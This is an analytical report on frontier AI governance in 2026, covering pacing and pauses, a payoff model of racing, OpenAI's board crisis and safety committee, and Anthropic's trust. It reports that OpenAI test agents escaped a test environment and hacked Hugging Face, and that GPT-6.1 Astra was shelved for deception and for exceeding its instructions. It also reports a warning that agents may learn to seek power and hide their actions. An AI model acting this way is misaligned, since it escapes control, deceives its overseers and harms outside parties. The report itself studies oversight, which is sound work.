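# Who Can Say No: Giving Advocates of Slower AI Development Real Decision-Making Power

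## What it takes to turn a warning into a decision

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and also the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Many people want frontier AI to develop more slowly, including campaigners, academics, employees of these companies and, since 2026, several of the people who run them. Almost all of them can warn, but very few can stop anything. A researcher who thinks a new model is dangerous can write a memo, sign a letter or resign, and the company can still release the model the next day.

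Some arrangements give advocates of caution binding power, or would if anyone adopted them. Inside a company, a board committee may have the right to halt a release, or a trust may choose the directors. A law, a regulator or a treaty might also bind the company from outside. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026), a paper on the institutions around frontier AI, separates the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, and finds that different people hold each of them with no structure connecting them. Companies build and decide, outside evaluators examine and warn, and governments regulate only within their own borders. The paper also distinguishes technical control from institutional control. Technical control means that someone could switch a system off, which is of little use without institutional control, meaning that some identifiable person has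 the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do so.

### Slowing, pacing and pausing

"Slowing" is a loose term, and people who use it often want quite different things. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance without stopping development, as when a company spends three extra months testing each model before it trains the next one. A pause halts the training or release of models above some level, for a fixed period or until some condition holds. For example, a company might train no larger models until an outside laboratory has confirmed its safeguards.

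The campaign group PauseAI wants an international pause under a treaty that China also signs, according to a passage from its website quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, would prefer the pause to come before the treaty. Its member Eli Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer of a deal is serious.

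People inside the companies mostly ask for less. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety bars (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), asks for pacing but says he does not mean halting training or technical progress. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with Amodei almost at once. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right but the details still needed work.

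### The ladder of influence

Influence over somebody else's decision comes in degrees. It helps to picture a ladder with five rungs: advise, publish, delay, appoint, block.

Advisers tell a decision-maker what they think, but the decision-maker can ignore them, as a patient can ignore a doctor's advice to stop smoking. Publishing the advice tells everyone else too, and their reaction can give the decision-maker a reason to listen. A restaurant critic can't close a kitchen, for example, but a bad review may drive diners away, so the cook has a reason to take it seriously. If diners don't care about the review, the cook can ignore it as easily as private advice.

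Delay is the weakest measure that takes some freedom away from the decision-maker. Stock exchanges, for example, halt trading when prices fall past a preset level. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that people wrote such rules while they were calm, so that nobody has to make the choice in a panic. But the halt is temporary, and everyone is free to sell once it ends.

Appointment power is the power to choose and remove the people who make a decision, without making it oneself. The owner of a football club, for example, hires and sacks the manager but does not pick the team. The top rung is the power to block, or stop authority, which is the recognised power to halt a training run, a release or a running system rather than just advise against it. Before a rocket launch, the controllers answer in turn, and any one of them can keep the rocket on the pad by saying "no-go", without having to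 win an argument first.

How to rank the strongest powers is debatable. The power to replace a board probably shapes a company more over several years than the power to delay one product. But it may be useless over a weekend, because the people who hold it may not learn about a launch until it happens.

It is also easy to confuse different levels of authority, since the people who hold them can have the same desks and badges. Amodei compares outside evaluators who work inside an AI company to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator without such backing can advise and perhaps publish. This seems right for now, but the evaluator's position need not be permanent. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, banking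 supervision itself began as an agreement among the banks, and legislators made it binding only later.

### Why no company wants to slow down alone

A company can slow its own work but not its rivals'. Rosenbacke and colleagues think that a company which paused while the rest continued could lose years of work and its place at the frontier, and leave the world no safer. Investors add to the pressure. Anthropic alone entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, according to an estimate from The Information cited in the same paper, and many of those commitments run for years. Countries face a similar problem with each other, as *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) also noted.

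A small example shows how this can trap people who all want the same thing. Suppose companies A and B share a market worth 10 units. If they move at the same speed, each gets 5. If one races while the other slows, the racer gets 9 and the slower company gets 1. Each company that races also lowers both companies' payoffs by 3 units, the expected damage from accidents, misuse and loss of control. The numbers are illustrative, and only their relative sizes matter.

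| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets −2, B gets 6 |
| **A races** | A gets 6, B gets −2 | A gets −1, B gets −1 |

Each company would rather they both slowed (top left, 5 each) than both raced (bottom right, −1 each). But if B slows, A gets 6 by racing and 5 by slowing. If B races, A gets −1 by racing and −2 by slowing. Racing is better for A by 1 either way, because it wins A 4 units of market and does A 3 units of damage, while the other 3 units of damage fall on B. The same is true for B, so both race and get −1 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

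A promise does not change any of these numbers. If A believes B's promise to slow, A still gets 6 by breaking its own. What would change them is an outside body that can penalise whoever races, say with a fine of 2 units:

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets −2, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets −2 | A gets −3, B gets −3 |

Slowing is now the better choice for each company, whatever the other does. Any fine above 1 is enough, even if it is less than the value of the market, because a company gains only 1 by racing. But if the body catches only one breach in four, the fine must be more than 4 to have the same effect.

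Suppose instead that the body has power over only A. A slows, B keeps racing, and A ends up with −2, which is worse than its result in the unrestrained race. This is the outcome company heads describe when they say they cannot go first. In the example, the damage to each company still falls from 6 units to 3. Whether it would fall in reality depends on how much B speeds up to fill the gap.

The example also makes the race look more inevitable than it is. If each racing company did 5 units of damage instead of 3, racing against a slow rival would bring 4 and slowing would bring 5, so a company would slow down alone out of self-interest. The claim "we cannot slow down alone" therefore partly reflects how a company's leaders weigh the danger against the market. Amodei (2026) more or less concedes this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came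 to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Karpf makes the same point less kindly, saying that Amodei was very concerned but not enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

Unlike the two companies in the table, real companies also interact repeatedly and can copy each other's good behaviour as well as the bad. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", and Altman's quick promise to give evaluators the same access as Anthropic did is a modest example. Not every unilateral delay is ruinous, either. OpenAI held back the launch of its Astra model in September 2026 to strengthen safeguards (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). But postponing one launch sacrifices much less than giving up a place at the frontier, so the delay is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if it had more to lose.

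Rivals who try to escape the dilemma by agreement may violate competition law if they jointly decide to hold back their products. Amodei has asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that competitors can talk about safety. Constantin notes that the European Union cannot offer an equivalent because it abolished individual exemptions in 2004. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call Amodei's request a ruse and propose their own structure for safety talks. Even if the request is sincere, permission to talk would not give anyone the power to impose penalties.

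### How the matter became urgent in 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) escaped a test environment at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI did not know at the time what its agents were doing, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, concluded in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that stopping this incident did not guarantee human control over more capable systems.

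Amodei gave the incident as one of his two reasons for writing *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in mid-September. The incident had harmed no one and done little economic damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His other reason was that AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). He thought this could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

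He proposed three steps, which he did not think had to happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators, meaning outside examiners, ongoing and employee-like access, so that they can verify its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for anyone else, and Amodei asked governments to require it of the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this needs government support, for the legal reasons above.
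3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible, and take seriously the difficulty of verifying that everyone complies.

On the ladder, embedded evaluators can advise and publish. They could tell the public that a company had broken its word, but they could not prevent it from doing so. Common limits could change the payoffs in the table if somebody enforces them, and the global step would extend those limits to competitors that American law cannot reach. The stronger steps are harder to take, and embedding evaluators is the only one a company could take by itself.

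Amodei had not always wanted a slowdown. He writes that proposals to slow or pause AI in 2023 "made little sense" because it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and studying their alignment (whether their goals match what people intend) was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two spent on them could greatly reduce the risk. This argument is plausible for research but less convincing for institutions, because legislators and diplomats need years to set up a regulator or negotiate a treaty, and they could have used the time since 2023 whatever the models were like.

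Amodei still rejects a pause. In his November 2026 follow-up essay, which also set out five principles for legislation, he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not get there first, that the benefits are large, and that it is possible to build AI safely. Lifland disagrees mainly about how much time the work will take. He expects that making the risk very small will require many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so a domestic slowdown would use up the lead before the work was done. Pacing among American companies might be enough for a slowdown of a year or two, but the many years Lifland expects would require an international agreement and make the case for an early pause much stronger.

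### Six questions to ask of any arrangement

A dull contract clause can give an advocate more decision-making power than a grand title does. Six questions help to establish how much power an arrangement really gives.

1. Who holds the power? Rosenbacke and colleagues insist on a named person, since a committee can spread a decision so thinly that nobody answers for it.
2. What can it stop? Someone who can block a release may have no say over training, or over a model that the company already runs internally.
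3. What does its holder see? A person who learns of a danger only from the company's own summary depends on the company to report it, and in the summer of 2026 OpenAI itself was unaware of what was going on.
4. Who can remove the holder? If those whom a veto restrains can also dismiss the person who has it, that person will think twice. A gentler version of the problem is capture, the process by which an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees.
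5. Has anyone used it? Rosenbacke and colleagues call a stop authority without any use or test "a claim, not a fact". They do not treat the number of stops as a score, however, and would rather know how many decisions changed after a challenge, before a stop became necessary.
6. Does it bind competitors? A power over one company can prevent that company's mistakes. It leaves the rivals' reasons to race where they were, and may hand them the market.

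## OpenAI: a nonprofit board and a committee that can halt releases

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and a nonprofit board still oversees it. In November 2023 that board used its strongest power and dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. He was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving. OpenAI has since changed its structure under agreements with two US states, and a committee of the nonprofit now has written authority to halt the release of a model.

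### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

The nonprofit ran on donations at first, but its directors soon concluded that donations would not pay for what they wanted to build. In 2019 they moved the staff and the business into a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. Microsoft invested $1 billion, later committed up to $13 billion and came to own 49% of the subsidiary. Fried and Reiter (2026) point out in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that the nonprofit's directors still fully controlled the subsidiary, chose their own successors and apparently had no duty except to the mission of building safe AI that benefits everyone. OpenAI warned investors in writing that they would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

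On 17 November 2023 the board's legal position was about as strong as a board's can be. Three of its six members worked at OpenAI, namely Altman, the president Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Helen Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley. At noon everyone but Brockman joined a video call, where Altman learned that he had been removed as chief executive and as a director. The board announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with it and named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. It needed nobody's permission to do this, and Microsoft heard a few minutes before the announcement.

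Brockman resigned the same day. Microsoft publicly stood by the partnership and privately pressed for Altman's return, as did other investors, led by Thrive Capital. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. One of them answered that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". That was probably a correct reading of the documents, but it can't have reassured employees. On 19 November the directors refused to reinstate Altman and hired Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, as the next interim chief. Microsoft responded by announcing that Altman, Brockman and some colleagues would join it to run a new AI laboratory.

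The next day nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned and Altman came back. Fried and Reiter count 700 signatures out of 770 staff, while Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, count almost 670 out of 700. According to the letter, Microsoft had promised a job to everyone who wanted one. Sutskever, who had helped remove Altman three days earlier, signed it too. Late on 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo, the only previous director to stay. Altman regained his board seat later.

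The directors lost because they had legal power over who was chief executive, but over almost nothing else that mattered. OpenAI's value lay largely in its researchers, who could leave. When 700 people threatened to resign, Microsoft's offer to hire them made the threat believable. Without it, they probably couldn't all have found equally good jobs in the same week. If the board had let the company collapse, the same people would have built the same technology at Microsoft, with no nonprofit overseeing them. By the fourth day, the directors probably had no option that would have served their mission better than giving in.

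*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that an independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, prompted Altman's dismissal. Many people remember the episode as a fight between safety and profit, and Fried and Reiter think worries about safety did play some part, because Altman was hurrying products to market and had reportedly clashed with Toner over a paper in which she criticised OpenAI's approach to safety.

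The two explanations overlap, because directors who don't work at a company learn about its models mostly from the people who run it. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Murati testified under oath in May 2026 that Altman had once told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. What Altman told her was incorrect, and when a lawyer asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said no. If a chief executive gives wrong information about safety reviews, distrust of him is a safety concern. But the directors did not make that argument publicly in November 2023, and they named no specific danger for staff to weigh against their jobs.

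### What the states obtained in October 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure that would have ended the nonprofit's control over the business. OpenAI is a Delaware corporation with charitable assets in California, so the attorneys general of both states had a say, and they used it to keep some of that control in place. The restructuring of October 2025 had four main parts:

1. The for-profit subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' interests.
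2. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company. That stake was worth $130 billion at the time, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).
3. The Foundation also holds a special class of shares, called Class N, which lets it appoint the company's directors and remove them.
4. The Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety, stayed with the Foundation, and the company agreed to give it a right of approval by contract.

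The Foundation's control comes from its Class N shares, which give it the exclusive power to appoint directors. With only 26% of ordinary votes, it could be outvoted by the other shareholders. Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics of the restructuring, noted in a comparison of the old and new structures that the Foundation's power to remove directors is not exclusive. Somebody else may therefore be able to dismiss a director, though only the Foundation could fill the empty seat.

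The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed on 27 October, contains the most detailed terms. On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider "only the Mission" and may not consider "the pecuniary interests of stockholders". This is stricter than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation's directors, who balance the two. A director who voted to release a risky model to avoid losing the market to a rival would breach this duty, but enforcing it would require proving the motive.

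Paragraph 11 lets the committee demand extra safeguards or stop a release altogether, even "where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". The last phrase is useful to a cautious committee because members can halt a release without showing that the model broke one of OpenAI's rules. For example, they can halt a model that passed every test if they think the tests were poor.

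Paragraph 11 mentions releases but not training runs or models that OpenAI uses only internally. That is a serious gap if no other provision fills it, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 came from a test of models OpenAI had not released. Paragraph 9 may fill it, because it provides for "an effective approval right" over company actions relating to safety and security, and describes the committee's oversight as covering "model development and deployment". The extent of these powers depends on a contract between the Foundation and the company. OpenAI had to give the contract to the attorney general but has not published it, and Not For Private Gain (2026) objects that outsiders cannot tell which decisions count as "safety and security".

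The state is mainly responsible for enforcement. Disputes under the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. The attorney general must receive 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company or a material cut in its Class N rights. This is weaker than a veto, but it gives the attorney general enough time to go to court. The Foundation can also give up its Class N shares. OpenAI reportedly plans to list on the stock market in 2027 or sooner, and Not For Private Gain calls on it to confirm that the Foundation's rights would survive the listing.

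### From the test results to the committee

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which safeguards each dangerous capability requires. Before a release, staff test the new model for those capabilities, and an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. Finally, the committee can require more safeguards or halt the release.

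Suppose a model scores just under the threshold for dangerous hacking ability. The advisory group recommends releasing it with extra monitoring, and Altman agrees. The committee could still hold the model back. It could also step in if the group advised against release and Altman overruled that advice. In both cases, though, the committee would rely largely on other people's tests and reports.

In *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, Caputo (2024) thought this was the weak point. Under the framework as it stood in 2024, the chief executive appointed the advisory group's members after consulting the board, membership rotated every year, and nothing protected members from dismissal. If the testers saw a danger and the advisory group disagreed, the group could recommend doing nothing. The board was meant to check the chief executive, but it got its information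 from groups he controlled.

The memorandum helps with this a little. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and must receive the information its directors regularly get, plus anything else they receive on safety. That information still comes from the company. The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The memorandum does require the company to provide staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs. It is discouraging that Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in May 2026 that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization".

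The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which tested its models, at the end of July 2026 and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team, and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, notes that neither side disputes the new division of work. For the committee, whether the team still formally exists probably matters less than whether anybody below Jain still combines a model's test results and worries about all of them together.

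### Has the committee stopped anything?

The committee has delayed models at least twice. Kolter testified in May 2026 in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an early backer of the nonprofit, had brought against Altman. He said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay", and that its questions before a final review had delayed a model many other times. He reported no pushback, according to the trial transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes.

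This is better evidence than a clause in a contract. Rosenbacke and colleagues prefer to measure decisions changed after a challenge, and by that measure the committee has a record, though a limited one. OpenAI has not said which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. A request that managers accept without argument is also weak evidence of what would happen if they refused, and there is no publicly known case in which the committee halted a release that management was determined to make.

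The most prominent model that OpenAI has withheld is GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September 2026 the company confirmed that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that OpenAI had planned to launch it in October and expected it to improve greatly on GPT-6 Astra, then only weeks old, especially at working without human help. Jain explained that the model had done badly on alignment tests. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task.

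The public evidence suggests that management made the decision. Jain, who gave the reasons, is an executive, and under the framework the decision belonged to Altman or his delegate. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, describes it as a "seemingly unilateral" decision by OpenAI. The committee may have asked awkward questions beforehand, as Kolter says it often does, and managers who know that a committee can halt a model have a reason to withdraw a bad one first. But nothing public shows that the committee ordered the model scrapped. The case is therefore weak evidence about who could make OpenAI give up a launch for safety, though it is good evidence that the company will sometimes do so. Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but objects that a private company should not be the one to make it.

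Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI could have foreseen and avoided the Hugging Face attack. In May, one team noticed that agents from separate tests were messaging each other, but did not understand what this meant. On 27 June, staff investigating suspicious activity traced it to the test in question and advised that stopping the test "was not required". On 4 July, agents crashed an internal server, and OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing three days later. One employee admitted that related incidents had "been happening for a while".

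The record shows that people at OpenAI saw signs of trouble and carried on, but it does not show how far up the company anyone reported those signs. It therefore does not establish some critics' claim that the leadership brushed warnings aside. Not For Private Gain says it does not know whether anyone told the committee. OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors it uses to read its models' reasoning were not running on these tests. It said that the committee would oversee the investigation, and that OpenAI would add safeguards, update the Preparedness Framework and slow its training in the meantime. The framework needed updating because it was last revised in April 2025, before the restructuring, and therefore did not mention the committee's power to halt a release.

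### Paul Christiano takes a seat

In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI some years before, to its board and to the committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He called these numbers subjective, a way of conveying how big he thinks the problem is. Few people with formal power at a frontier company have described the danger so bluntly.

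Christiano's reasoning starts from recursive self-improvement, which also worries Amodei. Christiano thinks that within six months of AI research being fully automated, this process could produce more algorithmic progress than the field has made in nearly a decade, and lead to AI far more capable than people. Companies also train their agents to get as much reward as they can, which may teach the agents to seek power and hide what they have done. He expects that if anyone builds such systems without much better alignment, humans will permanently lose control of them, and most people could die.

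He does not think that OpenAI, or the industry, is on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believes OpenAI could reduce it significantly "if OpenAI rises to the occasion", by improving its safeguards, sharing evidence about risk and slowing development where necessary. He said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and that the world should judge every developer by behaviour and results that outsiders can check.

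His powers differ between the two boards. As a director of the Foundation, he can vote, including on who runs the company's board, and he sits on the committee that can halt a release. On the company's own board he is an observer, so he can follow the discussion but not vote. The advantage is that he hears what the company's directors hear without taking on their responsibility for its profits. But he cannot halt anything by himself, and outsiders can't tell how many committee members he would have to persuade because OpenAI has not published the document that defines the committee's authority.

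His appointment may also meet an outstanding obligation. Under the conditions in the Delaware Attorney General's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, had to be off the company's board within a year. Christiano is the second. California's conditions call for one "current" director besides Kolter to serve only on the Foundation's board. Read literally, "current" could mean someone who was already a director in October 2025, and Christiano was not. California's attorney general may well not insist on that reading.

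### Does profit wear the mission down?

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call companies' tendency to shed their social commitments under market pressure "amoral drift." Their argument concerns takeovers. Suppose a shareholder would give up $100 to keep a company from polluting, and a bidder who plans to pollute offers her $10 more than her shares are worth. If the chance that her shares decide the outcome is one in 10,000, she values the expected harm from selling at only one cent, so she takes the $10. The other shareholders reason the same way, and the bidder takes over the company. Directors who expect this will pollute before a bidder appears, in order to keep their jobs.

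This mechanism hardly applies to OpenAI, because nobody can buy control while the Foundation keeps its Class N shares. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, therefore attributes the pressure instead to "superstakeholders", meaning employees and suppliers with large stakes in future profits. OpenAI shielded its board from shareholders but paid its scarce researchers partly in equity and relied on Microsoft for money and computing power. These two groups overturned the board's decision in November 2023.

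Some of the history fits the theory. In 2015 OpenAI described its work as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and in 2019 it dropped those words. It capped investors' profits at up to 100 times their investment until the 2025 restructuring removed the cap. But the staff letter is weaker evidence of greed than it seems. The signatories criticized the directors' competence and rejected the idea that OpenAI was moving too fast, and people with no shares might have signed after such a poorly explained dismissal. The withheld Astra model also counts against any simple version of the theory.

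Fried and Reiter worry about the opposite failure, in which the guardians of a mission do too much. Their example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board announced an end to sales through its Israeli licensee. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value in the fight that followed, and in 2022 it gave the licensee what he needed to keep selling the ice cream in Israel permanently. The board had hurt investors and brought about the opposite of what it wanted. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where the failed dismissal nearly destroyed the company and the most safety-minded researchers later left. They think the 2025 structure leaves OpenAI vulnerable to a repeat.

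Two cases are little evidence, and OpenAI is a weak example of guardians getting carried away by a mission if distrust rather than safety drove the dismissal. Still, the comparison suggests that the committee may be more useful than the old board because it can take smaller steps. When the directors dismissed the chief executive in 2023, investors and employees united against them. Delaying one model by six weeks would give people much less reason to unite against the committee.

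### Directors who sit on both boards

Not For Private Gain's September 2026 review counted Kolter as the only Foundation director who was not also a director of the company. With Christiano, there are two. The Foundation can dismiss the company's directors, but if those directors approved a reckless release, the decision to dismiss them would fall almost entirely to the same people.

Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals did, but says of directors who sit on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Two directors who joined both boards in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, also run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI. The memorandum requires directors who serve on both boards to attend annual training on their duties to each, which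 seems a mild remedy for a conflict of interest involving hundreds of billions of dollars.

Overlap has some advantages. A director who sits on both boards knows the business and cannot claim ignorance, and on safety questions the law gives both boards the same duty to the mission. Some research on foundation-owned companies finds that separation stops profit from taking over, while other research finds that these companies do best when the foundation's directors feel like owners. But the shared duty helps only if directors recognise that a question is about safety, and a director who spends most of the meeting on revenue may see the choice between releasing a model in October or in December as an ordinary commercial question.

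### A veto changes who gets the job

People who want more caution often propose giving a safety official a veto. But a company will choose a milder person for a job with a veto than for an advisory one, so a fair comparison is between a mild official with a veto and a tougher adviser. Suppose the adviser would notice eight of ten dangerous flaws and persuade management to fix four of those, while the mild official would notice three and block all three. The adviser would prevent four disasters and the official three. With other numbers the veto would prevent more, but the power to choose who holds it can matter as much as the veto itself.

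A company can also change who holds a veto after a veto-holder has made trouble. Unilever separated its ice cream business in 2025, and the new owner of Ben & Jerry's imposed a retroactive nine-year term limit that removed the chair of the independent board and two colleagues. The other independent directors resigned rather than sign the owner's code of conduct. The former directors are challenging the changes in court.

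Christiano's appointment is evidence against the most pessimistic version of this argument, because a board that wanted a docile committee would be unlikely to have picked him. But the board appointed him weeks after the Hugging Face incident, when OpenAI badly needed to look serious about oversight, and gave him only one vote among several. The next few appointments, made in quieter times, will be more informative. The Foundation's directors, including Altman, choose their fellow directors.

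### Protecting the people below the board

Caputo proposes protecting the staff whose reports the board depends on, as American law has protected members of independent agencies. Governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president can remove them only for cause. The Fed also funds itself from interest on the securities it holds, so Congress can't cut off its funding. These protections leave a president few ways to make the governors stimulate the economy before an election.

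At OpenAI, this would mean that the board ratifies appointments to the Safety Advisory Group instead of just being consulted, and that the chief executive could not freely dismiss the group's members or the testers who report to it. A fund that does not depend on the company's growth would pay for their work. Both groups would report directly to the board, so a worried tester could reach the committee without the chief executive's goodwill.

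Caputo accepts that this would slow the company down and cost money. American courts have also been turning against independent agencies, partly because such protections weaken the executive. Caputo answers that a president at least serves the public, while a company's leaders have other interests that need checking. The argument about selection applies here too, because a chief executive will vet candidates more carefully if he cannot dismiss them later, and board ratification only helps if the board is independent of him. The protection would have to cover the team as well as its members. The dispute over the preparedness team shows that a company can reorganize its safety work without dismissing anybody, and describe the change as innocent.

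None of this would bind OpenAI's rivals, and Fried and Reiter doubt that many firms will volunteer for overseers they cannot remove. Fan and Nguyen therefore propose amending corporate law to require every AI startup to have a safety committee on its board. That would spread the burden of caution more evenly, but requiring a committee would not make it more effective if it knew only what the chief executive told it.

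## Anthropic: a trust that appoints most of the board

OpenAI's safety committee has a written right to halt a release, whereas Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies mainly on appointment power. The five trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company, and they appoint and remove four of its seven directors. They can therefore change who runs Anthropic, but it is doubtful they can order it to stop anything. Since the company went public in November 2026, the trustees have also shared control with its seven founders.

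### One share and four seats

A company can issue several classes of shares with different rights. Anthropic created a class called Class T for the trust, which now holds a single share. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its listing, the holder of that share has general authority to elect and remove a majority of the board. The share earns no money and carries no vote on other shareholder matters.

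The trust gained its seats gradually. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who helped draft the original plan as the company's outside lawyers, explain it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trustees would first choose one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. The board has since grown to seven. On 14 April 2026 Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees had become a majority, but on 22 May one of them, Jay Kreps, resigned. Kingston, a professor of business ethics, pointed out that this left the trust's appointees as three of the six remaining directors.

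Kreps's seat was still empty on 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a reading of the company's charter by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). The trust's other three directors were Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix, Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Anthropic had not announced who appointed Liddell, so loops inferred by elimination that the trust had. Kingston came to think that Anthropic was counting its president, Daniela Amodei, as a trust appointee. It is odd that careful readers had to guess which directors the trust had chosen, since choosing them is its main power.

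### Who the trustees are

The trust had four trustees and one empty seat when Anthropic filed its prospectus in October 2026. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, and Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve. The newest trustee is the Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs, who helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating.

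Anthropic picked the first trustees, and trustees have since elected their own successors. They must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about new trustees but do not need their consent. Terms last one year, which Morley and colleagues present as a way to keep trustees accountable to one another. Short terms do make it easy to drop an idle trustee, but they also mean that a trustee who opposes the company can stay on only if her colleagues re-elect her.

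*Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the fifth seat fell vacant in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. His move proves nothing about how he voted as a trustee. But the trust's rules aim to keep trustees free of any financial interest in Anthropic, and a trustee who may want a job there has one, even if he owns no stake in the company. Many regulators address the same problem by making officials wait a year or two before joining a firm they oversaw, and the trust could easily adopt a similar rule.

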